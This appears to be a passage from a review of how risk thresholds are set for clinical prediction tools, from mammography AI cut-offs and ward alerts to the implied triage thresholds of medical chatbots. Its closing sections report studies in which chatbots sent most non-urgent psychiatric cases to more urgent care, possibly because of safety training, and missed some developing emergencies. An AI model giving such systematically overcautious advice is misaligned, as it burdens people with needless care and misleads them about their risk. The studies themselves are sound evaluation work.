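| Sensitivity | 95% | 98% |
| Specificity | 64% | 42% |
| Net benefit per 100 | 44.3 | 44.4 |

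A team that chose between the two versions by accuracy or F1 would reject the one with the better probabilities. The two versions are equally useful to someone with a 10% threshold, because the extra cancers found make up for the extra false alarms.

The AUC implies no particular cost ratio, but it also cannot show when a model applies a distorted one. If every risk from ADNEX were divided by 100, the AUC would stay the same, but even women who almost certainly have cancer would be advised against advanced surgery. The review therefore recommends reporting the AUC together with a calibration plot, a decision curve and a plot of the risks given to patients with and without the disease. When two models' decision curves cross, a developer could use a summary measure such as the one proposed in *Weighted Brier Score* (2024), but would first have to say whose decisions the model is for.

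## Thresholds set at installation or at the bedside

A model trained without costs does not come with a fixed threshold for action. Wynants and colleagues argue that the threshold should not be fixed in advance, because it is not part of the model. The model estimates how likely a disease is, and people can change their minds about when to act without changing that estimate. The paper's example is preventive treatment for cardiovascular disease. In 2013 a guideline from the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology lowered the usual risk threshold, and a later one from the US Preventive Services Task Force raised it. Each change would have made a calculator that displayed only "treat" or "don't treat" out of date, but not one that displayed the patient's risk.

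The claim fits risk calculators better than imaging software, whose scores often mean little without a cut-off. But imaging software can still let the user set that cut-off. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* describes an early version of Transpara, a program that looks for breast cancer on mammograms. By default, this version marks any finding that scores above 60 out of 100, but the user can choose a different number.

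### Four designs

Suppose a model estimates an 8% risk that a woman's ovarian tumour is cancerous. Her doctor could receive this result in four ways.

When the developer sets the cut-off, it tests the model on its own data, picks, say, 10% and builds that into the product. The hospital installs the software, and the doctor sees no flag for this woman. Nobody at the hospital has judged the cost trade-off, and the doctor may not know that the developer did.

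To set a hospital's operating point, a local team runs the software on past patients, counts the true and false positives at each cut-off and chooses one. If it chooses 6%, the doctor sees a flag for the same woman. The team can choose a cut-off that matches the performance of human readers. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* used a cut-off of 40 out of 100, which gave the AI the specificity of an average radiologist. The team can also start from the cost ratio. *Using Health Economics Tools to Enhance the Clinical Utility* (Hendrix, 2020) compared methods of choosing cut-offs for 28 mammography algorithms. Cut-offs chosen by decision curve analysis led to about as many years of healthy life as those chosen by a full simulation of screening and its consequences, so a hospital that knows its cost ratio may not need a more elaborate method.

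Software can display a probability, such as "8%", without making a recommendation. The doctor and patient then compare the figure with a threshold, which may be the patient's, the doctor's or a guideline's. Wynants and colleagues think such a figure can be valuable even when the model is only moderately good at telling apart patients who will and won't have the outcome, as with estimates of the chance of pregnancy for couples who have trouble conceiving.

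With a tailored recommendation, the woman first answers questions about the two errors, and the software converts her answers into a threshold. If her threshold is 6%, the software recommends surgery, and if it is 10%, the software recommends waiting. (Of the pathways that Birch and colleagues compare, their two favourites are this one and a displayed probability read by a clinician who knows the patient's values.)

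| Design | Who sets the threshold | What the clinician sees | What must be true of the model | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's cut-off | Developer, before sale | Flag or no flag | Local patients and equipment produce scores like those in the developer's data | Scores shift and nobody at the hospital notices |
| Hospital's operating point | Local team, at installation and at later reviews | Flag or no flag | Scores rank patients well and stay stable between reviews | The team uses old or unrepresentative data, or chooses a cut-off to suit its workload |
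| Displayed probability | Doctor and patient, at each decision | A risk, such as 8% | Risks are calibrated at every threshold in use | The doctor ignores the figure, or applies a threshold the patient doesn't share |
| Tailored recommendation | Patient, through her answers | Advice, ideally with her risk and her threshold | Risks are calibrated at every threshold in use | She misunderstands a question and gets wrong advice that looks personal |

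A hospital can combine these designs, for instance by flagging patients above its own cut-off and also showing each patient's risk.

### Calibration at every threshold in use

A fixed cut-off can work with a score that isn't a probability. If the threshold is 10%, the team only has to find the score at which about one patient in ten has the disease. An adjustable threshold requires calibration across the whole range in use.

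Suppose a model is accurate for predicted risks up to 15%, but 40% of the patients it puts at 20% have cancer. A hospital with a 10% cut-off flags these patients anyway, so it has no reason to notice the error. But a patient with a threshold of 30% would see "20%" and decline an operation she should have had. By the formula for a mismatched cut-off, she loses (0.40 − 0.30)/0.70, or about a seventh of the value of finding a cancer.

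Google's mammography AI has a milder version of this problem. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested it on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services. The AI somewhat overestimated the risk for Asian women and for women in their fifties, but mainly at higher cut-offs than any of the services would use. A fixed cut-off therefore avoided most of the error for these women, but patients who chose their own thresholds could have been affected by it. Kelly and colleagues say the scores are not perfectly calibrated as probabilities, and suggest research on adding a step to convert them into calibrated probabilities.

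Checking calibration at low risks takes a lot of data. Among 1,000 patients with a true risk of 2%, we would expect about 20 to have the disease, but the number could easily be 11 or 29 by chance. A developer would need several thousand patients with risks near 2% to distinguish that risk reliably from 1.5%, and about as many near each other low threshold. A sensible compromise is to let people adjust the threshold only within the range where someone has checked the model's calibration. For ADNEX, that range might be 5% to 40%, which clinicians considered reasonable.

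### What a lower cut-off gains in breast screening

In Denmark and Britain, two people read each screening mammogram, and further review settles disagreements. Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2023), in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, ran a later version of Transpara on 257,671 Danish mammograms and simulated its use at two cut-offs. On a scale from 0 to 10, a cut-off of 9.57 matched the first human reader's sensitivity, and a cut-off of 9.71 matched that reader's specificity. There were 2,041 cancers, including those found between screening rounds.

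| Readers | AI cut-off | Cancers found | Recalled for tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First radiologist alone | none | 1,301 | 2.7% |
| AI alone | 9.71 | 1,197 | 2.7% |
| AI alone | 9.57 | 1,301 | 4.0% |
| Two radiologists | none | 1,509 | 2.7% |
| AI and one radiologist | 9.71 | 1,522 | 2.7% |
| AI and one radiologist | 9.57 | 1,555 | 3.3% |

When the AI worked alone, lowering the cut-off by 0.14 points increased recalls by half. It found 104 more cancers and produced about 3,360 more false positives (calculated from the published rates), or 32 for each extra cancer. When the AI worked with a radiologist, the same change found only 33 more cancers, with about 50 false positives for each, because the radiologist already caught many of the cancers that the AI missed at the higher cut-off. A vendor therefore cannot know which cut-off is right without knowing who else will read the images. For example,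 a programme willing to accept 40 false positives per extra cancer should use the lower cut-off if the AI works alone and the higher one if it works with a radiologist.

The figure of 50 is imprecise because it depends on only 33 cancers. The simulation also counted a cancer as found if the readers flagged a mammogram taken up to two years before the diagnosis, although tests at the time might not have confirmed it. But the numbers for human readers are similar. *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* studied Dutch radiologists, who judged 2.26% of mammograms abnormal. Raising that share by one percentage point would find 0.29 more cancers per 1,000 women, with about 33 more false positives for each extra cancer found. Lowering it by one point would miss 0.65 more cancers per 1,000 and avoid only about 14 false positives for each extra cancer missed.

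The main studies compared screening with and without AI, not different cut-offs, so they don't show how many cancers a programme would find at another cut-off. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with 80,033 women, the AI's score determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, and recalled 2.2% of women with AI and 2.0% without. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study without random assignment, reports 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, with slightly fewer recalls (37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3).

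*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled recall rates from six studies. AI reduced recalls by about a fifth in two studies, raised them by 13% in one and made little difference in the other three. The review attributes these differences to where each programme set its threshold and how it settled disagreements, and says that the operator also chooses how much of radiologists' time to save. That is plausible given the Danish simulation, though the six programmes differed in many other ways.

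*Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening* (Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues) compared women screened in Denmark's Capital Region before and after the screening programme introduced AI. Diagnostic Imaging (2024) reports that halfway through the period with AI, the programme raised its cut-off score from 5 to 7, and examinations scoring below the cut-off counted as normal. Recalls then fell from 2.69% to 2.26% of women, and false positives from 1.82% to 1.47%.

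Subtracting the false positives from the recalls leaves 8.7 cancers found per 1,000 women before the change and 7.9 after it. If the new threshold caused the falls in both false positives and detection, the programme avoided only about four false positives for each cancer it no longer found, which is a poor exchange by any of the ratios above. The share of invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes also fell, from 85.5% to 70.2%. But the two groups of women attended at different times, and chance could explain the fall in detection. Lauritzen and colleagues say small numbers and large monthly variation may explain the lower share of cancers without lymph node spread.

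### When patients, scanners or software change

A cut-off can stay the same while the trade-off it represents changes. Suppose that a clinic sets its cut-off at the score where patients have a 10% risk, and that 20% of all its patients have the disease. GPs then start to refer more healthy people, and the prevalence falls to 5%. Sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but the odds of disease at every score are multiplied by:

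(0.05/0.95) / (0.20/0.80) = 0.21

The risk at the cut-off is now 2.3%, so the clinic accepts 43 false positives for one more true positive. It used to accept nine, and nobody has changed the settings.

A displayed probability also becomes wrong, because the software still shows "10%" for a patient whose risk is 2.3%. The clinic can correct this by multiplying the odds by 0.21, and the displayed probability is then right whatever threshold is used. If the software instead applies a fixed cut-off to an unexplained score, someone has to find a new cut-off. Multiplying the odds works only if the model's scores are distributed as before among sick patients and among healthy ones. If GPs also began to refer sick patients at an earlier stage, the clinic would have to recalibrate on new cases.

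A different scanner can change the scores an AI system gives. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, set cut-offs for three AI systems on one group of Swedish mammograms and applied them to another. When cut-offs set on Philips images were applied to GE images, the systems found 13% to 33% fewer cancers. In the reverse case, they found 11% to 33% more, but with 63% to 442% more false positives. When cut-offs set on women in their forties were applied to women of all ages, the systems found 19% to 36% more cancers and produced at least twice as many false positives.

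Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, found a similar problem in a Swiss programme with three kinds of scanner. They ran a commercial AI on 22,673 past mammograms, first with a cut-off of 23 out of 100 for all three kinds of scanner and then with a separate cut-off for each.

| Scanner | Flagged at 23 | Own cut-off | Flagged at own cut-off | Screening cancers missed: at 23, then at own cut-off |
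|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 37 | 12.9% | 2, then 4 (of 62) |
| Philips | 5.0% | 16 | 8.4% | 12, then 8 (of 33) |
| GE | 22.7% | 30 | 17.2% | 2, then 2 (of 20) |
| All | 18.6% | | 12.7% | 16, then 14 (of 115) |

Separate cut-offs reduced the number of flagged mammograms by almost a third, but on the Philips scanner the AI still missed about a quarter of the cancers that radiologists had found. Moving a cut-off can't fix a model that ranks patients badly, and Blum and colleagues say that programmes may have to stop using an AI on some scanners. There is also no standard correction for each make of scanner. The Swiss AI gave Philips images unusually low scores, whereas in the Swedish simulation a cut-off that suited Philips images was too high for GE images.

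Blum and colleagues also built a cost judgement into their cut-offs by maximising the Youden index, which accepts more false positives per extra cancer detected when cancer is rarer. Counting all the cancers in the study, the implied ratio is about 158 false positives per extra cancer on the Siemens scanner and 244 on the GE scanner. The ratios differ only because a smaller proportion of the women on the GE scanner had cancer. Fixing one cost ratio and finding the matching score on each scanner would be fairer, though 20 or 30 cancers per scanner are too few to do this precisely.

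Blum and colleagues also see a case for a single threshold, because radiologists who read images from several scanners may misinterpret a score if its meaning depends on the scanner. If the software converted each scanner's scores into calibrated risks, a displayed 2% would mean the same on all of them. The hospital could then use one threshold and still account for the differences between scanners.

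Software updates can shift the operating point too. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Transpara on 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The old version gave the top score of 10 to 10.1% of examinations, and the new one gave it to 10.7%. The share of cancers scored 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5% among those found at screening, but hardly changed among those that appeared between screenings. A programme that flagged every examination scored 10 would have flagged 46 more cancers after the update, along with 596 more examinations without cancer, or about 13 for each extra cancer. Most programmes would welcome that change, but it would have happened without anyone deciding on it. The new version also gave lower scores to 11 screen-detected cancers that the old one had scored 10, so an update that is better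 on average can be worse for some women.

Google's system met several changes at once when Kelly and colleagues ran it in the background at 12 London screening sites in late 2023 and early 2024, without affecting anyone's care. They had used older data, from around 2016, to set a cut-off for each of the two screening services that ran the sites. After about two weeks they found that the AI's recall rates were far above those of the first human readers:

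| | AI, first cut-off | First reader, same period | AI, adjusted cut-off | First reader, same period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The AI still ranked women about as well as it had on the older data, so the cut-off was the main problem. Newer scanners probably contributed, since in the earlier part of the study the AI recalled 10.9% of women examined on a newer scanner model and 6.3% of those examined on an older one from the same maker. Kelly and colleagues wanted the AI's recall rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. After the adjustment, the AI just met this target at one service but was still more than five points above the first reader at the other. Screening found only 73 cancers over the whole trial run, too few to measure how many more the AI would have missed with the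 higher cut-offs.

Programmes tend to monitor recall rates because they are available within weeks, while missed cancers can take years to appear. But the threshold can change even when the recall rate doesn't. If cancer becomes more common among the women screened, as happened after the adjustment in London, a programme with a fixed recall rate will not recall some women whose risk would previously have been high enough.

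### Setting the cut-off for ward alerts

Many hospitals use software that watches inpatients' records and alerts staff when someone may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, or is otherwise getting worse. A local team typically chooses the cut-off from a table of expected alerts, as in the hospital programme described earlier. Suppose that a hospital has 200 inpatients, of whom four will deteriorate in the next day, and that its team sees these options:

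| Cut-off | Alerts a day | Correct alerts | False alerts | Extra false alerts per extra correct alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8 | 2 | 6 | |
| Medium | 18 | 3 | 15 | 9 |
| Low | 58 | 3.5 | 54.5 | 79 |

Moving from the medium cut-off to the low one adds 79 false alerts for each additional patient found. A team that would accept at most 20 should choose the medium cut-off. The overall average at the low cut-off is much lower, at about 16 false alerts for each correct one, which a team might think acceptable for a condition that can kill. The decision depends on the added false alerts in the last column, which is easy to leave out of such a table.

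Ward alerts also differ from a screening test in how much harm a miss does. The software assesses an inpatient repeatedly, so a patient who falls just below the threshold at noon may cross it at two o'clock. The threshold should be high if that two-hour delay makes little difference, and lower if it matters a great deal, as it can in sepsis.

Recalibrating an alert is harder than recalibrating a scan, because a useful alert changes the outcome it predicts. If nurses respond to alerts and prevent half of the expected deteriorations, flagged patients will deteriorate half as often as the model predicted. A team that recalibrated the model to match that lower rate would lose some of the alerts that were helping patients. To avoid this, the team would need to account for the treatment that flagged patients received, or compare them with patients whose alerts staff didn't see.

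Before choosing a cut-off, a hospital has to decide whether to use the tool at all, and that decision has its own threshold. Mikkelsen (2026), in *Deployment-Specific Benefit and Harm in Clinical Artificial Intelligence*, calculated one for a correction to the numerical representations that software uses to search clinical notes. The correction improved some systems and made others worse. Mikkelsen found that using it everywhere was worthwhile only if the probability of benefit was at least 0.50, though this figure ranged from 0.32 to 0.70 under different technical settings. The threshold works like a treatment threshold, but it applies to the probability that a system will benefit rather than to a patient's risk of disease. A value of 0.50 therefore implies that the typical gain and the typical harm are about equally large.

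A hospital couldn't look up the probability of benefit, because nobody had evaluated the correction in any of the 55 published systems that Mikkelsen examined. Testing it locally took fairly few documents. With 10 documents, the test had a specificity of only 33%, so it would have approved the correction for most of the systems it harms. With 75 documents, the specificity was 97%. One configuration that did worse on a standard benchmark did better on all four sets of hospital notes. The study covers searching notes rather than diagnosis, but it supports the lesson from mammography that hospitals should test a tool on their own data before relying on someone else's setting.

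### What people do with a displayed probability

A displayed probability is useful only if it influences the decision. The GPs whom Kostopoulou and colleagues studied mostly kept their answers after seeing an algorithm's estimate. Some may already have judged the risk about right, but others probably gave the estimate little weight.

People may also absorb a model's general level of confidence without learning which cases deserve it. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, from November 2026, 300 online participants with no relevant training judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 images and learned the right answer after each. They then judged another 100 and saw an AI's prediction after each, and finally judged 180 without help. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which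 were too cautious for a model that was right about 94% of the time. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, most of them below 10% or above 90%, and a third saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

The participants started out much too confident. Only those who had seen the overcautious probabilities became better calibrated, and their calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, where 0 is perfect. They had become less certain in general, but no better than the others at telling easy images from hard ones. Accuracy started at about 70% and rose by three or four percentage points in all three groups.

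Diagnostic tools should still display accurate risks rather than overcautious ones. The experiment tested novices in a single session, after the AI had been removed, whereas a doctor with a patient needs the right number at that moment. Suppose a display halved the log odds of each risk. A true risk of 4% would appear as 17%, and a woman with a threshold of 10% would agree to an operation that she would refuse if she knew the true risk. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* recommends keeping the accurate probability available and labelling any version altered for teaching. The main lesson for clinicians is that seeing many calibrated risks may not by itself teach them to estimate risk better.

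Patients differ in how much they want to do with such a number. Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues surveyed 51 patients at a Belgian hospital and interviewed 16 patients and 11 physicians for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026). Some patients wanted more information so they could stay involved in decisions, while others preferred to rely on their doctors. This difference is another reason to have a default threshold.

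None of the mammography trials and programmes described here tested thresholds tailored to women's preferences. The knee arthritis trial mentioned earlier comes closest, but it measured how informed and involved patients felt when choosing a treatment for a disease that had already been diagnosed. These trials therefore provide no evidence that tailored diagnostic thresholds leave patients better off.

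Such a trial would have to be large, because tailoring changes the advice only for patients whose risk lies between their own threshold and the default. If the default is 10% and a woman's own threshold is 6%, tailoring would change ADNEX-based advice for about six in every 100 women. In a trial of 1,000 women with that threshold, half of them receiving tailored advice, tailoring would change the advice for only about 30. Recruiting patients whose thresholds are far from the default would be more efficient.

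### Fixed or adjustable, by clinical setting

The case for a fixed cut-off is strongest when there is no time to consult the patient. Wynants and colleagues accept that emergency triage calls for risk groups tied to set actions, and few patients with suspected sepsis could answer a questionnaire about false alarms. A patient's chance of an alert also shouldn't depend on which nurse is on duty. A cut-off set by the hospital suits these settings better than one set by the vendor, because the number of false alerts that staff can handle varies between wards.

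A fixed cut-off is also easier to test, since a trial's result applies to the setting that the trial used. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that nearly 700,000 women will take part over three years. That is long enough for scanners and software to change. If the sites kept the same cut-offs throughout, the operating point could drift as it did in London, but if they adjusted them freely, nobody would know exactly what the trial had tested. The trial could instead fix the rule for setting the cut-off and let the cut-off itself vary. For example, it could test the rule "recall every woman whose calibrated risk is above 2%", which would still make sense after a new scanner was installed.

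Adjustable settings are easier to misuse than fixed ones. A department that is short of staff could quietly raise its cut-off, and a clinic that earns money from each scan could lower it. Regulators may limit who can authorise such changes, and a hospital can discourage misuse by recording every change with its reason and the number of patients it affects. A fixed cut-off prevents this misuse but may still reflect the vendor's interests when it chose the number.

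A screening programme has to choose a default threshold because most women never discuss their results with anyone before the decision on recall. It can base that default on an explicit cost ratio, convert the ratio into a cutoff score for each scanner and check the cutoff after every software update. A woman who wants a different threshold could still ask for one.

The case for adjusting the threshold is strongest in planned consultations, such as those about whether to have a prostate biopsy or surgery for an ovarian tumour. The patient has time to think, reasonable thresholds vary widely, and a doctor is there to explain the number. Showing the probability with a default threshold marked would serve most of these patients. A tailored recommendation could help those who find it hard to turn their feelings about the two errors into a decision, but for now it should be used only in trials.

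## Language models that advise without a stated threshold

Consumer chatbots already give medical recommendations without anyone having asked users what level of risk they would act on. For example, a chatbot may tell someone with a tight chest and a cough to go to the emergency department, or to see a doctor this week. Nobody wrote a cut-off into its code, because a language model generates answers from patterns it learned in training. But if its advice changes from "see a doctor" to "go now" as cases become more dangerous, it must change at some level of risk, and that level is the chatbot's implied threshold. Sending people to hospital once their risk of an emergency reaches 5% in effect means accepting 19 needless visits to find one more emergency.

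### How training and instructions set the threshold

Yu and colleagues argue that human values enter a model at every stage of its creation and use, as they already did with much simpler tools such as eGFR, an equation that estimates kidney function from a blood test. Its developers chose whose data to use, which measure of accuracy to aim for and which facts about the patient to include. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting for race. The adjustment made the estimates more accurate, but critics said it could delay Black patients' access to transplants, and a national task force then recommended an equation without it. Doctors use eGFR cut-offs to decide who is eligible for a transplant, so changing the equation's inputs could make a patient eligible even if the cut-off stayed the same.

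Cost trade-offs can enter a language model at many more points. Developers choose and filter the text it learns from. Contractors then write examples of good answers, and raters rank the model's own answers so that it can be trained to produce the kind they prefer. Yu and colleagues note that OpenAI used only about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, an early model of this type.

Suppose raters compare two answers to a man with a 2% risk of a heart attack, one sending him to hospital and the other suggesting an appointment with his doctor. If they usually prefer the first, training will tend to push the model's threshold for sending people to hospital below 2%. The raters have then imposed a cost ratio of at least 49, probably without considering it. A class weight has the same kind of effect, but developers can look up its value, which they can't do for the raters' ratio.

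Whoever deploys the model can shift the threshold again with instructions, for example by telling it to answer as an insurer. The user's wording can also shift the threshold, as the tests below show.

### Measuring an implied threshold

The simplest method is to vary the risk and keep everything else the same. Suppose that a tester describes a 50-year-old man with chest pain, changes only the sentence that gives his risk of a heart attack, and puts each version to a chatbot 20 times:

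| Stated risk | Answers that send him to hospital |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 of 20 |
| 2% | 4 of 20 |
| 4% | 9 of 20 |
| 6% | 13 of 20 |
| 10% | 19 of 20 |

The chatbot would send the patient to hospital half the time when his risk is about 4.5%, which corresponds to a cost ratio of about 21. A tester could repeat this for other symptoms, since the threshold may differ between them.

Real users rarely know their risk, so Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, use cases that describe only the patient. They ask the model for the probability of an emergency in one conversation and for its advice in another. Over many cases, they fit a curve that relates the two. In its simplest form it is:

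log odds of referral = *a* × *p* − *b* × (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the model's own probability, *a* reflects the cost of a missed emergency and *b* the cost of a needless referral. The threshold is *p* = *b*/(*a* + *b*), where the log odds are zero and referral is as likely as not. If *a* is 12 and *b* is 1.5, the threshold is 11% and the cost ratio, *a*/*b*, is 8. This method is much like inferring doctors' thresholds from their prescriptions, except that the researchers can ask the model for its estimate of the risk in every case.

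Asking a model directly for its cost ratio works badly, at least with the older models tested in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026). The costs that GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 reported matched 24% to 60% of their decisions, while costs fitted to the decisions matched 61% to 82%. Adding a probability to the prompt also changed the implied costs and made the models less likely to postpone a diagnosis. The first method may therefore find a different threshold from the one that applies when a user only describes symptoms.

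The newer study covered six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each at three levels of reasoning. With no instructions on how to weigh errors, all six weighted missed emergencies more heavily than needless referrals, but by very different amounts. The weighting also changed with the level of reasoning, so a developer who adjusts that setting to save money could unintentionally change the threshold.

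### Missed emergencies and false alarms

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service, in January 2026. Within days, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. They report the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). For cases with a single right answer according to doctors, these were:

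| Right course of action | Advice correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 35% | 65% | |
| See a doctor within weeks | 93% | 1% | 6% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 77% | 22% | 1% |
| Go to the emergency department | 48% | | 52% |

The service was too cautious with minor complaints and not cautious enough with emergencies, so no single cost ratio describes this pattern. Sorting cases into four levels of urgency takes three thresholds, and the service had a low threshold for involving a doctor and a high one for sending someone to hospital.

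The 52% comes from 33 of 64 answers about only two conditions. ChatGPT Health gave advice that was not urgent enough in 28 of 32 answers about a worsening asthma attack and 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. It missed no emergencies in a separate set of 128 answers about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta. The failures were therefore in emergencies that were still developing. In borderline cases, adding a sentence meant to anchor the judgement raised the share of answers with shifted advice from 3% to 13%.

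A spokesperson for OpenAI told Pulse that the company welcomed independent research, but that the study did not reflect how people typically use the service, and that the company keeps updating the model. The first objection has some support. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave one version of each of the 60 cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On the four emergency cases, the share of answers scored as not urgent enough depended heavily on the format:

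| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| A patient's own style | Free text | 50% |
| A patient's own style | One of four letters | 21% |

Every free-text miss was scored as "see a doctor within 24–48 hours", but the answers typically told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to hospital at once if, for example, a blood ketone test was high. Across all 60 cases, about 60% of free-text answers included such conditions. Pauker and Kassirer's two-threshold model allows for testing before deciding, but the original evaluation forced the chatbot to choose without more information. A conditional answer is safe only if the patient can do the test and acts on the result.

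A physician who checked a sample of the free-text answers rated 20 of 23 as safe, and did not agree that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, needed to go to the emergency department. So the 52% figure is a poor estimate of how many people ChatGPT Health would harm. But the experiment also shows that a model's threshold depends on how the question is asked.

Yamin and colleagues reanalysed the original test and attribute the problem more to the threshold than to medical knowledge. All the models they tested were good at ranking emergencies above other cases, with an AUC of 0.95 to 0.99. ChatGPT Health found 48% of emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to hospital. Other model families, given no instruction about how to weigh errors, found 94% to 100% of emergencies and sent 12% to 28% of the other patients to hospital. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini,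 the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral, the share of emergencies it found rose by roughly 50%.

Needless referrals did not rise, which suggests that the threshold was not the only fault. If it had been, lowering it should have produced more false alarms. Yamin and colleagues accept that the service found fewer emergencies than it could have found using the model's own probabilities at the same rate of false alarms, perhaps because it did not apply a consistent threshold. They could not test the original version of the service, which is no longer available.

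Psychiatric cases produced the opposite error. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, gave each chatbot 112 cases at four levels of urgency. The chatbots rated 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%) as less urgent than they were. Of their 786 errors, 763 were in the other direction. When a patient needed to see someone within a week, 80% of the answers were too urgent. (Microsoft, which makes a competing health assistant, employs some of the researchers, as well as two of Yamin's co-authors on the reanalysis.)

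The chatbots put the cases in a similar order of urgency and differed mainly in their thresholds. Those that missed fewer emergencies raised more false alarms. Weilnhammer and colleagues fitted a simple rule to each chatbot that moved its boundaries between levels. With this rule, the chatbots gave more accurate advice and missed no more emergencies than before, although the team tested it only on reworded versions of the same cases. They suggest that the chatbots may be so cautious because their training data was full of stories about worsening mental illness, or because of safety training after publicity about chatbots and mental health. Newer versions did not consistently do better than older ones from the same developer.

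### Chandak's audit of models' priorities

Advice also depends on values that a ratio of two errors leaves out, such as respect for a patient's refusal of treatment. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin et al., 2026) compared such values in 12 language models and 25 American physicians. It used 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. In one, the doctor must either hold a psychiatric patient against his will or discharge him. Language models drafted the cases, and physicians rejected 60 of the 110 drafts they reviewed.

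For each option, the researchers recorded whether it promotes, violates or does not affect four principles of medical ethics: autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. They then estimated how much weight each principle would need to explain a model's choices, with the four weights adding up to 100%. A model that keeps choosing what the patient wants over what seems safest gets a high weight for autonomy.

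Each model answered every case ten times, and the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times in 82% of the cases. The physicians were far more divided. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of them chose the same option. The models' answers were no more variable in the cases that divided the physicians. The models' explanations usually mentioned values on both sides, so a user could read a balanced discussion without learning that the model would give nearly everyone the same advice.

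Autonomy had a weight of 43.7% for the physicians as a group, but only 6.1% to 12.8% for GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The other eight models were no further from the group's overall profile than most individual physicians. Rewording a case changed less than 9% of the models' decisions, compared with 3% when the researchers asked again with the same wording. Reversing the values at stake changed 23%, so the models were responding to the content of the dilemmas.

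The exact weights are less certain. When other physicians reassessed which principles each option served, only two of the 12 models kept the same full ranking of the four principles, though the models furthest from the physicians were largely the same. The physicians were volunteers, mostly recruited through academic hospitals, and might not represent doctors elsewhere, let alone patients. OpenAI partly funded the research, and one of its models was among the four outliers. Developers have since released newer models, and Chandak and colleagues warn that each profile holds only for the version they tested.

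Consistent advice gives patients equal treatment, which is also an argument for England's 3% rule for cancer referral. But NICE published that threshold and has to answer criticism of it. A patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can also see another doctor, but will usually get the same answer if they ask the same chatbot again.

### Values In the Model labels

In *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI* (NEJM AI, 2026), Isaac Kohane and other members of a project on responsible AI in healthcare propose publishing each model's priorities on a "Values In the Model" label, similar to the nutrition label on food. The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* explains that some tools may put saving money first, while others favour patient autonomy or aggressive treatment.

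The developer would supply part of the label, stating, for example, whether it had trained the system to recommend more procedures. The rest would come from tests on a large library of dilemmas. For each group, such as patients, clinicians or insurers, the label would show how often the system's choices matched the majority's. It would also separate values about sharing resources from values about the care of one patient. In one of the proposal's examples, a woman in hospital with anorexia refuses food supplements. Clinicians split 47% to 53% over whether to respect her refusal or use a feeding tube, and 14 language models also disagreed. The label would show which option a model tends to choose without marking either as correct.

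In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) ran a small pilot to find out what such a label might contain. With no patient preference stated, GPT-5.2 rated the aggressiveness of its own advice 4 out of 5 in a heart case and 3 in a cancer case, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet rated its own advice 2 in both. A single rating per model would hide the difference between specialties in GPT-5.2's ratings.

For diagnosis, such a rating would also be too vague. A patient couldn't tell from "leans towards intervention" whether a chatbot would send her to hospital at a risk of 2% or 20%. A more useful label would give the implied threshold for a particular decision, along with the instructions and answer format the testers used. It would need updating whenever the developer changed the model.

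### Whether a stated preference changes the advice

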